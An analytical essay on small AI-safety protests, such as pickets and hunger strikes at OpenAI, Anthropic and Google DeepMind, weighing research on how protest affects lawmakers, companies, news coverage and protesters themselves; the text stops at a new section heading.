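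ControlAI gets this support by contacting politicians, briefing them and asking them to sign a statement. About half of the previously uncommitted politicians it met reportedly agreed. Both debates took place before any AI safety march in London had drawn hundreds of people, so large crowds weren't needed to get the subject into Parliament.

Of the possible effects of protest on lawmakers, a letter to Google DeepMind from August 2025 looks most like a real one, but emails to MPs could account for many of its signatures without the protest. Two months before the letter, about 60 people had stood outside Google DeepMind to complain about its safety reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter made much the same complaint. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed it, while PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025)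 lists 63. PauseAI organised both the protest and the letter, and its members had emailed their MPs asking them to sign. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary who signed, spoke of the danger of companies treating their commitments as optional, which he could have learned about from the letter itself.

The protest may have helped less directly, if some of the protesters outside DeepMind in June later wrote to their MPs. Miller's path was longer, from joining a picket in May 2023 to being thanked by an MP in December 2025. If the picket contributed to that outcome, none of the statistical studies would detect it.

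## Whether companies respond to pickets at their offices

Protesters outside an AI lab can't vote its managers out, and the lab holds no public hearings where they could speak. The managers answer mainly to shareholders, but they also need customers to keep paying, staff to stay and regulators to leave them alone. If none of these groups notices a picket, it does the company almost no harm.

Customers are the least likely to notice a picket at an AI company's office, because they use ChatGPT and Claude online, often thousands of miles from San Francisco. Staff have to walk past the protesters, but investors and regulators will usually hear of a picket only if a reporter writes about it. However, a chief executive who wants to grant a demand can do so far more quickly than an MP can change the law.

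### The cost of refusing and the cost of giving in

The political scientist Joseph Luders studied how businesses and officials in the American South responded to the civil rights movement. He distinguishes the disruption cost, which is what a target loses because of protests while it refuses the protesters' demands, from the concession cost, which is what it expects to lose by giving in. In *Local Struggles*, Luders (2010) describes targets weighing both costs along with what third parties are likely to do.

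Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out the four responses that Luders predicts:

| | Giving in is cheap | Giving in is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Protest costs the target little | It follows local custom | It resists |
| Protest costs the target a lot | It gives in | It wavers between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

If a lab paused its most advanced work alone, its rivals would carry on with theirs, so its concession cost is very high. Two dozen people protesting outside its office impose almost no disruption cost. Luders's scheme predicts that a lab in this position will resist, and that even a very disruptive campaign would only make it waver.

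Publishing a safety report is a much smaller concession. It takes staff time and may delay a release or reveal something embarrassing, but the company can go on building and selling its models. If neither publishing the report nor putting up with the picket would hurt the lab much, it is likely to do whatever is customary. Picketers might then help by pointing out that the lab is breaking a custom, especially one it has promised to follow.

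Luders (2012), in *Patterns of Regional Change*, argues that each set of demands and tactics has its own mix of costs, even within one movement. Elliot Callender's conditions for ending his hunger strike also differ in cost. Halting all AI development would end most of Anthropic's business, while a product warning headed "AI might kill everyone" would cost the company far less. TechSpot notes that Anthropic had already told investors about this possibility in its prospectus.

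The warning would still have a downside, partly because of how third parties might react. Anthropic also disclosed before its share sale that its technology had passed a threshold requiring precautions against self-improving AI. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* that prominent accelerationists, who want faster AI development, and others responded in a statement that accused the company of being disingenuous about safety. A warning on every product would probably provoke them again.

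Luders's scheme leaves out what the people in charge believe. Turner and De Fazio applied it to Northern Ireland in 1968, where William Craig, the home affairs minister, faced high costs whether he resisted the civil rights movement or gave in. Under the scheme, he should have wavered, but he resisted throughout, lost his job and went on opposing the movement for years. An AI executive who believes the world is safer with his company in the lead might resist a pause as stubbornly. One who shares the protesters' fears might concede more than a protest of that size could force him to.

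### What worked at lunch counters

The best evidence that protest can make businesses concede comes from the sit-ins of 1960, when Black students occupied seats at lunch counters that served only white customers. In *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, Biggs and Andrews (2015) compared 334 southern cities, accounting for local activist groups, politics and economic conditions that might have produced both protest and desegregation. Sit-ins in a city greatly raised the chance that its lunch counters would desegregate, and so did sit-ins nearby.

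The first of that year's sit-ins, in Greensboro, North Carolina, involved four students. But by mid-April the campaign had spread to more than 60 cities, and Greensboro's lunch counters didn't desegregate until 25 July, nearly six months after the first sit-in. By then the protests had cost one Woolworth's store about $200,000 and halved its profits for the year, according to its manager. An AI picket has no comparable way to stop sales. Even when Stop AI's members sit in front of OpenAI's doors, they block employees rather than customers.

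The shops also had a coordination problem similar to the one AI companies face. In Austin, the managers of two national chains refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them. In Nashville, six stores solved this by desegregating at the same time. Stop the AI Race asks for something similar when it calls on each lab to promise to pause if all the others do. But Nashville's six stores were in one city, where a committee could bring the owners together, while the leading AI labs are in several countries and no local official can convene them all.

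### What protests do to share prices

Protesters who can't stop sales may still worry investors. The sociologists Brayden King and Sarah Soule examined 342 protests against American companies between 1962 and 1990, all reported in the *New York Times*. On average, the companies' shares did 0.4 to 1 percent worse than expected, according to *Stock prices drop when protests make headlines*, a summary from Brigham Young University, where King then worked.

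To estimate what would have happened without the protest, King and Soule looked at how each company's shares had moved with the market over the previous 239 days. They then calculated

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return),

where a is the share's usual daily gain when the market is flat, and b is how strongly it follows the market. Suppose a is 0 and b is 2. If the market rises 1 percent and the share rises 1.5 percent, its abnormal return is −0.5 percent.

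They added up these daily figures from 20 days before each protest to five days after, starting early in case investors had heard about it in advance. The total averaged about −1 percent, or −0.4 percent when they left out companies with other major news in the same weeks, such as a merger or a lawsuit.

Unlike most research on protest, this study is largely about small crowds. The average turnout was about 90, and turnout had no statistically significant effect. The estimated effect of 1,000 more protesters was a further fall of 1.5 percentage points in the share price, with a margin of error from a 3.3-point fall to a 0.3-point rise. Size could therefore matter when thousands of people turn up. The same estimate implies a difference of about a twentieth of a point between a protest of 24 people and one of 60.

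Press coverage had a clearer effect. Each extra paragraph in the *New York Times* was associated with a further fall in returns of a tenth of a percentage point, and the typical article had eight paragraphs. Returns were also almost four points lower for protests that lasted more than a day than for shorter ones. This is weak evidence that a hunger strike would lower returns, because fewer than one protest in ten lasted that long, and people may protest for longer when a company is already in serious trouble.

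The subject also mattered. Returns were about 4 points lower when protesters raised labour issues and 5.6 points lower when they raised consumer issues. These made up 20 and 7 percent of the protests, so their combined contribution to the average was roughly

0.20 × 4.05 + 0.07 × 5.55 = 1.2 points.

That is more than the whole average fall, which suggests that protests about other subjects did little or nothing to share prices. But King and Soule say their findings changed little when they left out the labour and consumer protests. If the subject does matter, a picket about human extinction should worry investors less than one by the lab's own engineers, or by customers who say its product harmed them.

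AI companies may also be hard to hurt in this way because few companies get more press coverage than the leading labs. King and Soule found that share prices fell less at companies that had already received a lot of coverage, presumably because investors had less to learn from a protest.

Nobody can yet repeat the calculation for Anthropic. Its shares began trading on the day of the November protest at its offices, so there were no 239 earlier days of trading to compare with, and the share sale was much bigger news than the protest. Even if Anthropic had a long trading history, a single case would show little, because the 26-day returns in King and Soule's data typically varied by almost nine percentage points from one protest to another.

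A fall in the share price may not be enough to change a company's behaviour either. Biggs and Andrews note that studies of share prices show that protest can impose costs, but not whether those costs are large enough to make companies concede.

### Google DeepMind's missing safety report

The protest at Google DeepMind in June 2025 is a useful test because the protesters' immediate demand was easy to meet and Google had already promised most of it. Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organisations such as government safety institutes had helped test them, according to Briefly's *Google violated AI safety commitments British lawmakers say in an open letter*.

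In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. About a month later it published a short one, which gave some results from its own tests but didn't mention outside testing. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* says that Google did this "under pressure". Google later added a vague reference to "external testers", but refused to tell Fortune whether any government had been involved.

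PauseAI described all of this on the protest's sign-up page, so it happened before the protest, and the protesters can't take credit for the model card. They were objecting to how late it came and how little detail it gave.

PauseAI protesters held a mock trial outside DeepMind's office on 30 June. One had flown in from Philadelphia, Loubser reported in a local newspaper article, *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*. PauseAI asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which governments and outside groups had tested each model and when. Google does not seem to have replied publicly to the protesters.

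The politicians' letter followed on 29 August. According to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025), the letter also asked Google to clarify what it meant by deployment, explain its cooperation with government testers and publish a timetable. PauseAI gave the letter to TIME before publishing it. The magazine established in August that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, which Google had refused to say in the spring.

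A couple of months later, Google did give the institute early access to its next big model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI's British organisers point to the timing. The letter may have helped, because it publicly embarrassed Google over government testing. But Google may already have planned to give the access, and it doesn't appear to have published the definition or the timetable that the protesters wanted.

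The sequence of events fits Luders's prediction for a demand that is easy to meet reasonably well. Google moved part of the way towards a standard it had signed, and it took the first step before anyone picketed. The protest may have helped PauseAI settle on its three requests, which Google then received again with the names of 60 lawmakers attached.

### Replies to the people outside

Anthropic did not immediately respond when Gizmodo asked about Callender's hunger strike, according to Davis, and it seems to have made no public reply to Callender's demands by early December. Guido Reichstadter, who fasted at Anthropic for 30 days in 2025, delivered a letter to its chief executive, which also seems to have received no public answer. The most visible response to protests at AI offices has come from the police, who have arrested people for blocking the doors at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

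Staff may have been friendlier. Callender says several Anthropic employees talked to him and were sympathetic, as were some people he believed were from the investment firm a16z, according to InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026). This is weak evidence, because it is his own account and InternetUA got it from another website. The article also seems to garble his remarks about bad press and going on to OpenAI.

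Even if the conversations went as Callender says, employees can be kind to someone who hasn't eaten for three days without changing what they do at work. An engineer who resigned or refused to work on self-improving AI would put far more pressure on Anthropic, because skilled staff are hard to replace. No employee of an AI company seems to have said publicly that a picket or hunger strike led them to do either. By July 2026, 1,200 employees had signed the petition for a way to slow AI, which shows that many staff are worried but not that protests caused their worry.

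A company's silence is also hard to interpret. If press coverage does more damage than the protest itself, managers worried about a protest have a good reason to ignore it in public, since any reply gives reporters more to write about. A change of policy would be harder to hide, and no AI company seems to have announced one in response to a protest at its offices.

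## Which small protests get into the news, and how they are described

Most small protests never reach the news, and a company can easily ignore a protest that goes unreported. Researchers estimate how many are missed by comparing news reports with police records, which can include unreported protests because organisers often need a permit.

*Images of protest*, by McCarthy, McPhail and Smith, examined news coverage of demonstrations in Washington, D.C., in 1982 and 1991. Of 3,065 demonstrations, the local newspaper covered 6.9 percent, a national newspaper 3 percent and television 2.1 percent, according to Wouters, in *From the Street to the Screen*. *Size Matters* (Biggs, 2015) puts the median size at about two dozen people, though the size recorded was usually the number the organisers expected. The crowd outside OpenAI in October 2026 was about that size.

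Demonstrations of 25 people or fewer made up over half of the Washington total, but only 7 percent of the American demonstrations in a large dataset compiled from the *New York Times*. Someone who relied on that newspaper would think pickets like the one at OpenAI were rare, though in Washington at least they were normal.

### What gets a protest covered

Oliver and Maney (2000), in *Political Processes and Local Newspaper Coverage of Protest Events*, studied Madison, Wisconsin, a state capital with about 200,000 inhabitants and two daily newspapers at the time. They found police records of 242 rallies, marches, vigils and other protests from 1993 to 1996, and searched the newspapers for any mention of each one in the six months before or after it. Forty-six percent of the protests appeared in at least one of the newspapers.

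| People at the protest | Number of protests | Share that a newspaper mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 22 | 18% |
| 6–15 | 39 | 21% |
| 16–30 | 56 | 39% |
| 31–99 | 80 | 58% |
| 100–499 | 36 | 64% |
| 500 or more | 9 | 100% |

These rates are generous, because a single line announcing a rally counted as coverage. The crowd sizes are also rough. Two-thirds of the police records did not indicate the size, so Oliver and Maney estimated it from similar events and their own knowledge of the city. If they remembered well-publicised protests as bigger than they were, crowd size affects coverage less than it appears to in the table.

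Television is much harder to get onto. Wouters compared police records of 4,582 protests in Brussels between 2003 and 2010 with the evening news on two Belgian channels, which together covered 11 percent of the protests. Size was the strongest predictor of coverage. A protest of fewer than 26 people that was average in other respects had a 4.3 percent chance of appearing, while one of more than 5,000 had a 51 percent chance.

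Small groups can improve their odds of news coverage by choosing the right subject, place and day. Madison's newspapers mentioned 73 percent of protests about issues before the state legislature, but only 42 percent of those about other disputes. They mentioned 53 percent of protests at the state capitol, where political reporters already worked, and 30 percent of those held outdoors elsewhere in the city, away from the university. Protests on Mondays were also more likely to be covered, probably because the legislature didn't meet and reporters had less to write about. The newspapers mentioned only 27 percent of vigils, though there were just 15 of them.

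Protesters can also go to an event that reporters are already attending. Madison's newspapers mentioned nine of 15 (60 percent) of the protests at speeches or hearings, compared with 40 percent of stand-alone protests without permits. Stop AI's legal team used the same method when it had Sam Altman served with a subpoena on stage, though it may not have had the press in mind.

Props and costumes especially help small groups. Wouters studied what he calls symbolic actions, such as Amnesty International supporters in orange overalls acting out torture at Guantánamo Bay. These actions had a 17 percent chance of getting on television, about 12 points higher than otherwise similar protests. Disruption, which included blocking traffic, violence and arrests, raised the chance to 21 percent. Disruptive protests also got longer reports and more headlines, while symbolic ones didn't. But disruption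 can reduce support for a cause, so the coverage a blockade gets may not help its organisers.

Novelty and conflict can matter more than size in getting a protest into the news. In April and early May 2020, Americans held 245 protests against pandemic shutdowns, which drew fewer than 50,000 people in total, or about 200 each. Mathis (2020) contrasts their heavy coverage with that of the Lights for Liberty protests against immigrant detention, which drew more than 100,000 people on one day in July 2019. The shutdown protests were new and provocative, and they were about the subject that already filled the news. McCarthy and colleagues found that protesting about a subject already in the news was a great advantage in Washington.

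These findings help explain why a lone hunger striker outside Anthropic could get several stories. Larger crowds generally get more coverage, but in Madison size made little difference among protests of 15 people or fewer. At that size, the subject and the spectacle probably matter more than a few extra people.

### Ten pickets of 30 people

A picket of 30 people would have had a 39 percent chance of a mention in Madison. If ten such pickets each had that chance, and what happened to one had no bearing on the others, the organisers could expect

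10 × 0.39 = 3.9 pickets to be mentioned,

and the chance of at least one mention would be

1 − (1 − 0.39)¹⁰ = 0.99.

Coverage is much less likely on Brussels television, where crowds slightly smaller than 30 have a 4.3 percent chance of being reported. At that rate, ten pickets would produce 0.43 television reports on average, with a 36 percent chance of at least one.

Real pickets aren't independent, because the same news surrounds them all. Suppose AI is in the headlines in half of all months, and a picket then has a 70 percent chance of a mention. In the other months it has an 8 percent chance (these numbers are invented). The average is still 39 percent. But if a group holds all ten pickets in one month, the chance that nobody mentions any of them is

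0.5 × 0.30¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.92¹⁰ = 0.22.

The group can still expect 3.9 mentions on average, but its chance of getting none has risen from under 1 percent to 22 percent. Spreading the pickets over the year would reduce that risk. Waiting until AI is in the news would be better still, if the organisers can gather 30 people at short notice.

In Madison, the number of protests rose from 68 in 1995 to 77 in 1996, but the number that newspapers mentioned fell from 42 to 27, so a reader would have concluded that protest was declining. Oliver and Maney suspect that coverage of the presidential election took up the space.

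One picket may also affect whether the next gets covered. An editor who has just run a story about 30 people outside OpenAI has little reason to run a similar one a week later. But *Making their Mark?* (Wouters and Lefevere, 2023) cites research in which widely covered protests made it easier, for a while, for later ones to get covered. In Madison, protests that belonged to a series were no more likely to be covered than others. When activists there held seven protests about abortion within a few weeks, the newspapers mentioned only one.

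### The protest paradigm

Communication scholars use the term "protest paradigm" for reporters' habit of describing a protest vividly without explaining what the protesters want. *Reporting demonstrations* (Wouters, 2015) describes it as a routine template for covering protest. Stories that follow it concentrate on costumes, odd characters and clashes with the police, which tends to weaken the protesters' case.

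Journalists have ordinary reasons for focusing on arrests. *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) points out that protesters have to show why a chronic problem deserves more attention today than it did yesterday. An arrest is obviously new, whereas the chance that AI will kill everyone may be far more important but changes little from week to week.

Smith and colleagues distinguish episodic reports, which describe a single event, from thematic ones, which explain the wider problem. Protesters usually want thematic coverage but have to stage an event to get it. According to *From Protest to Agenda Building*, The CI Global's summary of the published study, conflict at a protest made the coverage less about the issues in the Washington data. Television coverage was more thematic than print coverage, perhaps because television covered so few protests and chose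 ones whose subject was already in the news.

The difference can affect whom or what audiences blame for a problem. Smith and colleagues describe field experiments by Shanto Iyengar, published in 1991, in which people typically held individuals responsible after episodic stories but were more likely to blame wider social conditions after thematic ones.

If stories about AI have the same effect, someone who reads a profile of Elliot Callender may think about his health and character instead of Anthropic's research. But the standard examples of episodic news, a mother on welfare and a terrorist bombing, each give readers a person to blame for the problem. Readers are unlikely to blame a hunger striker for AI, so the result may not apply to him. The experiments on extreme protest tactics don't test this, because they varied what the protesters did, not how a reporter described the same protest.

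Other research suggests that the paradigm is only a tendency. Wouters and Lefevere examined 1,277 television reports about protests in Brussels between 2003 and 2019, and only 21 percent described the protest as disruptive. Police records show disruption at 4 percent of Brussels protests from 2003 to 2010. The two figures measure disruption differently, but it seems to have been several times as common in television reports as at the protests themselves. Much of that gap probably arises when editors choose which protests to cover.

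Television news can also show protesters' strengths. Wouters and Walgrave (2015) looked for signs of protesters' worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment in Belgian news reports and concluded that journalists cover demonstrations in these terms.

Newspapers also differ in how they cover the same protest. Gaede and Oliver (2026) compared coverage by the *New York Times* and two Black newspapers of four episodes of protest about police violence in New York in the late 1990s. The *Times* quoted the police extensively and typically portrayed protesters as angry or politically motivated, while the Black newspapers had different priorities. A group that gets a hostile report from one outlet may therefore do better to approach another than to change its protest.

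### Four reports of small AI protests

Recent stories about AI protests fit the paradigm only in part.

| Report | Protest | Was the demand stated? | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQED | About two dozen people at OpenAI, San Francisco | Yes, in the first sentence | None found |
| GeekWire | Protesters in costume at OpenAI, Bellevue | Only as opposition to "AI expansion" in the headline and summary | None found |
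| TechSpot | Hunger striker at Anthropic, San Francisco | Yes, in the headline, with all eight conditions in the text | None found |
| HotAir | A few dozen marchers, San Francisco | Yes, with ridicule | None found |

KQED began its story by explaining that the protesters wanted a pause on AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits on the technology. It reported the small turnout without mockery.

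Coverage of the Bellevue protest seems to fit the paradigm better. On 14 August 2026, demonstrators in hot pink "AI agent" vests walked into the lobby of OpenAI's office near Seattle with balloons and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". The headline of Bishop (2026), *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*, tells readers how the protesters were dressed but not what they wanted OpenAI to do. Still, the costumes probably helped the protest draw the national attention that Bishop mentions, and the word "rogue" at least hints at what worried the protesters.

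TechSpot treated the hunger strike with some humour, remarking that two of Callender's conditions for stopping, a collapse of civil infrastructure and a serious decline in his health, "both sound pretty sensible". But its story was also fairly thematic. It called worries about self-improving AI understandable and explained what the term means. It also reported that Anthropic had said in June that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, and had acknowledged that an AI able to build its successor could be harder to control.

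HotAir, a conservative site, republished part of an article by Eastman from another site, Legal Insurrection. Eastman compared the marchers' warnings to earlier episodes of "mass hysteria" and took their custom T-shirts as a sign that the movement wasn't grassroots. But Eastman also reported that the marchers wanted an emergency response to the AI race, and quoted a *New York Post* report that they had asked San Francisco officials to declare an emergency. This hostile account reported a clearer demand than GeekWire's headline did.

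The four published stories suggest that a clear demand can get reported even when the coverage mocks the protest, though four stories are too few to show how journalists usually treat small AI protests. "Put this warning on your products" is short enough for a headline, unlike a plan for a treaty.

### Attention that was coming anyway

How much a news story helps a protest depends partly on who reads it. KQED serves the Bay Area, so its report could reach OpenAI's staff and people living near enough to join the next rally. TechSpot describes its readers as tech enthusiasts. HotAir's readers may not have heard of the protest otherwise, but an account that calls it hysteria is unlikely to recruit many of them. Politicians may notice coverage too. Contexts' *How the media makes protests matter* describes a study of six European countries, which found that protest influenced parliaments only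 through media coverage. However, a brief mention on a back page is of little use to organisers, as Maney and Oliver observe in *Political Processes, Social Networks, and Local Newspaper Coverage of Collective Public Events* (2003).

Organisers usually hope that a story about their protest will lead to more stories about their cause. Wouters and Lefevere tested whether this happens by tracking how much Belgian television covered each protest's subject in the four weeks before and after it.

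| Attention to the subject | Share of protest reports |
|---|---|
| No significant rise in the week after the protest | 39% |
| A rise that had already begun the week before | 29% |
| A new rise that lasted one week | 25% |
| A new rise that lasted longer | 7% |

Protesters can plausibly claim credit for at most the last two rows, which add up to 32 percent, and even that may overstate their effect. The new rises that lasted one week averaged less than two percentage points of the news, and the week's total included the report about the protest itself. A newscast had about 23 items, so one report was about 0.6 percent of a channel's news for the week, or roughly a third of such a rise. Some protests will also have coincided with the events that provoked them, which television would have covered anyway.

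News attention after a protest depended more on what was already in the news than on what the protesters did. Turnout, disruption, unity and other features of the protest explained 7 percent of the variation in later attention, while earlier news attention and events such as disasters or continuing crises explained 24 percent. Attention grew most after protests about a crisis or sudden event that was already getting more coverage, and in those cases it is hardest to tell how much the protest added.

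Combining the two Belgian studies gives a rough estimate for a small picket. A protest of fewer than 26 people had a 4.3 percent chance of getting on television, and 32 percent of reports came before a new rise in attention:

0.043 × 0.32 = 0.014.

That is about one picket in 70. The true share is probably lower, because the protests in the second study averaged 4,000 people, and a tiny protest that gets a few seconds of airtime is less likely to start anything. Reporters' existing interest in AI companies could raise the share for AI pickets.

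The AI protesters of late 2026 mostly took up subjects that were already in the news. The Bellevue demonstrators took their theme from that summer's stories about rogue AI agents, and Callender started his hunger strike four days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Reporters would have written about both subjects anyway, but the protesters may still have changed what some of the stories were about. TechSpot had already reported Anthropic's warning to investors that AI could end humanity, but a story about putting that warning on the product appeared only because of the hunger strike.

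## What protesting does to the protesters

A picket that no newspaper reports may still change the people who took part. They may learn to organise or make friends who share their worry, and some may still be campaigning years later. If so, a protest's main effect is on its participants, and organisers should judge it partly by what those people do next.

How protesting changes people is hard to test because those who protest already differ from those who don't. *The biographical consequences of protest and activism* (Vestergren, Drury and Hammar Chiriac, 2016) reviewed 57 papers on how activism changes activists, and only six had data from before people took part. One of the six was about Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi.

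### Freedom Summer

In 1964, civil rights groups recruited volunteers for Freedom Summer, a project to help register Black voters in Mississippi. Many of the volunteers were white students from the North. About two decades later, the sociologist Doug McAdam came across the original application forms, including those of people who were accepted but never went. McAdam told Gibson (2010), in *The Problem of Solo Civic Engagement*, that he now had two groups that looked similar just before the summer, only one of which went to Mississippi.

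McAdam had forms from 720 people who went and 241 who withdrew. His follow-up study, *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989), compared 212 volunteers with 118 of these "no-shows", according to a student's summary. Both groups had been politically active before 1964, but afterwards the volunteers were much more active, and the difference lasted. The volunteers also started full-time work later, earned less and divorced more often.

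Nearly all the volunteers were still involved in progressive activism 20 years later, according to a newspaper report that Good Authority quotes. That alone is weak evidence that taking part kept them active, since many of them might have stayed active anyway. The comparison with the no-shows is stronger evidence. It is also much better than comparing activists with the general public, because everyone in it had volunteered for the same risky project.

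McAdam himself found, though, that those who went already belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had closer ties to other participants. Each of these could also make someone more active later. A no-show who had been frightened, or who had needed a summer wage, might have drifted away from politics even if they had gone to Mississippi.

McAdam tried to separate these influences with a regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties* (2008), a review of his book on the project, reports that going to Mississippi had by far the largest coefficient, at about 5, ahead of earlier memberships and the number of fellow volunteers a person was still in touch with in 1970. This ranking may mislead because the Mississippi coefficient gives the whole effect of going, while the others give the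 effect of one more membership or one more volunteer. Someone still in touch with ten volunteers would get ten times that effect.

Volunteers who kept in touch with one another were the most active of all. Their friends may have kept them involved, or they may have kept meeting old friends because they stayed involved.

### When taking part makes people less active

McAdam later made a similar comparison for Teach For America, which places graduates in schools with few resources for two years. This time the people who had finished the programme were less active afterwards than those who had turned down a place. About 20 percent of those who finished felt disillusioned, and they were also very likely to think they had been ineffective teachers. Without them, the difference disappeared. (This test is a little generous to the programme, since some of those who declined would presumably have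 ended up disillusioned too.)

McAdam suspects the main difference was that the Freedom Summer volunteers lived together, surrounded by a hostile white community, while many of the Teach For America teachers were alone at one in the morning, marking. He told Gibson that being president of a school's French club probably does more for someone's later involvement than taking a course that includes community service. Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach For America* adds that the organisers of Freedom Summer had radical aims and wanted the volunteers to keep working for social change elsewhere.

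He found that people who finished Teach For America were less likely to vote than those who had declined a place, but a later study of the programme's applicants reached the conclusion in its title, *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout*. Those who declined may have had other plans that kept them just as involved, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

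Although teaching differs from protest, AI protesters also risk disillusionment. Someone who joins a picket expecting OpenAI to change course within months will probably be disappointed, and may conclude that pickets don't work. Irreplaceable's plan doesn't promise federal rules until 2030, so its supporters at least have a reason not to give up in the first year.

### Paying students to march

The best evidence on whether attending one protest leads people to attend another comes from Hong Kong. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) studied the pro-democracy march held there every 1 July. In 2017 they offered randomly chosen students at one university HK$350, about US$45, to do a five-minute task at the march that would help estimate the size of the crowd. To account for any effect of the money itself, they made other students a similar offer to count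 passengers at metro stations a week later.

Of the 849 students with complete data, about 45 percent received the offer to attend the march. Only 1.2 percent of the students without that offer marched in 2017, and the offer raised turnout by 10.6 percentage points. A year later, with no payment, turnout was still 5 points higher among those who had received it. Dividing one effect by the other, as in the rainfall studies, gives

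5.0 / 10.6 = 0.47.

For students who marched in 2017 because they were offered payment, marching raised their chance of marching again in 2018 by about 47 percentage points. A similar share of unpaid marchers had returned in other years, usually between 24 and 43 percent from one year to the next.

The researchers also varied how many of a student's classmates received the offer. They sorted the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and made the offer to none, about 1 percent, half or three-quarters of the study participants in each group.

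| Share of the group that received the offer | Effect on turnout in 2017 | Effect on turnout in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% (at most one student) | +13.3 points | −3.3 points |
| 50% | +10.5 points | +2.9 points |
| 75% | +10.5 points | +8.4 points |

The offer worked about equally well in all groups in the first year, but its effect lasted only where at least half the group had received it. Students in those groups also reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people. Bursztyn and colleagues think such friendships make marching more enjoyable and easier to arrange. In groups where 75 percent of students had received the offer, over 40 percent of the recipients who planned to march in 2018 did so, by far the highest rate in the study. The researchers found no convincing evidence that changes in political beliefs explained the lasting effect.

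Random assignment makes this study much stronger than the Freedom Summer comparison, but few students changed their behavior. The offer led to about 40 extra marchers in 2017 and 19 in 2018. The evidence on students who received the offer without their classmates is even weaker, because there can have been only about 20 of them. If one more of them had marched in 2018, their turnout would have risen by about five points, enough to make the effect positive.

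It is also unclear that marching together is what mattered. About 1,100 students took the original survey, or 11 per group. In a group where eight received the offer and 12 percent of those marched,

8 × 0.12 ≈ 1 student

would have been there. Most of the marchers therefore had at most one or two classmates from the study with them. One companion may be enough to start a friendship that brings someone back. Or the offers may have got classmates talking about politics whether or not they marched, in which case the division above credits the march with an effect that partly came from those conversations.

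In the experiment, classmates who hadn't received the offer were not noticeably more likely to march, even when many people around them had. This suggests that word of mouth is a weak way to recruit protesters. An AI group that wants newcomers to return may do better to invite several friends at once than to invite one and hope that she brings the others.

### Confidence, burnout and divorce

Vestergren and colleagues sorted the changes in their 57 papers into 19 kinds. Many were welcome, such as gaining confidence and learning how to organise or deal with bureaucracy. A campaigner against a new road in London said that after years in the area they had felt a sense of community for the first time. Some people moved on to other causes, which helps new movements such as Pull the Plug, which has a founder who came from Extinction Rebellion.

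Activism can also harm the people who do it. In a study of New York's tenant movement, 38 percent of participants found the burdens greater than the rewards, which led to burnout, or emotional exhaustion. Women campaigning over illnesses among Gulf War veterans described losing old friends they no longer had much in common with, and one blamed the movement's high divorce rate on activism. Some of the London road protesters felt powerless after police evicted them and felled a tree they were trying to save.

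Violence against protesters may make them more open to violence themselves. After the National Guard killed students at Kent State University in 1970, 27 percent of the activists surveyed said the events had made them much more violence-oriented, compared with 6 percent of students who had stayed away. Nothing like this has happened at an AI protest, and a trespassing arrest outside OpenAI is far milder.

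A group of animal rights activists whose campaigns kept failing protected themselves from burnout by focusing on what they had achieved, such as raising the issue with the public. The same habit could help AI protesters keep going, but it could also lead them to continue with protests that aren't working.

Most of these findings come from the United States, and the evidence on marriage, children and religion comes from activists of the 1960s, when society was changing for everyone. Only 21 of the 57 papers followed people over time, so some of the confident organisers may have been confident before they joined.

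### Two hours outside an office

Vestergren and colleagues are fairly certain that attending one protest won't transform anyone's way of life. Fillieule and Neveu, in *Activists’ Trajectories in Space and Time*, similarly think that the effect on people's lives very likely depends on how long and how intensely they were involved. Freedom Summer volunteers spent weeks living with other activists, while a picket can take less than a day.

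Milder involvement can still affect people. *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements* (Giugni, 2008) describes surveys of ordinary participants in the student and antiwar protests of the late 1960s. They held more liberal views and married later than people who hadn't protested. One study in Vestergren's review did have data from before people protested. Future protesters and their classmates were equally religious in their last year of high school, but eight years later the protesters were much less involved in religion than their classmates. Other experiences in those years, such as university, could have caused some of the difference.

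Another two hours of protesting probably changes very little for people who are already committed. If 20 of the 24 people outside OpenAI would have campaigned against AI anyway, the picket can turn only the other four into activists. The regulars may still benefit if seeing one another keeps them from quitting.

Small protests have an advantage over large ones here, because a newcomer in a crowd of 24 can talk to most of the others in an afternoon. If nobody talks to her, her experience is closer to that of McAdam's lonely teachers. At the assembly after the London march of February 2026, people talked in small groups, which made it less likely that a newcomer would go home without talking to anyone.

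### What AI groups know about their recruits

No AI protest group seems to have published figures on how many members, organisers or donors first got involved through a protest, or how many of them stayed. PauseAI's British branch says a large fraction of its members had never done any grassroots campaigning before. If these newcomers return, protesting probably changes them more than it changes veteran campaigners.

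The branch's clearest examples of volunteers going on to do more come from PauseAI's London training conference in June 2025, not a picket. The German group left with renewed purpose and organised a petition that 150 professors signed, and the conference inspired another volunteer to initiate and pay for the next one, in Brussels. The organisers also find it easier to get people to sign up for a conference than for a protest, so they hold the two close together and use the conference to recruit for the protest.

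There is even less evidence about donors. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year, and until 2026 PauseAI's international organisation paid for all of it. An appeal to individuals raised about £5,000. It had only just begun, so the small total doesn't show that protesters won't give, but after three years of protests the branch still could not fund itself.

### When a group grows

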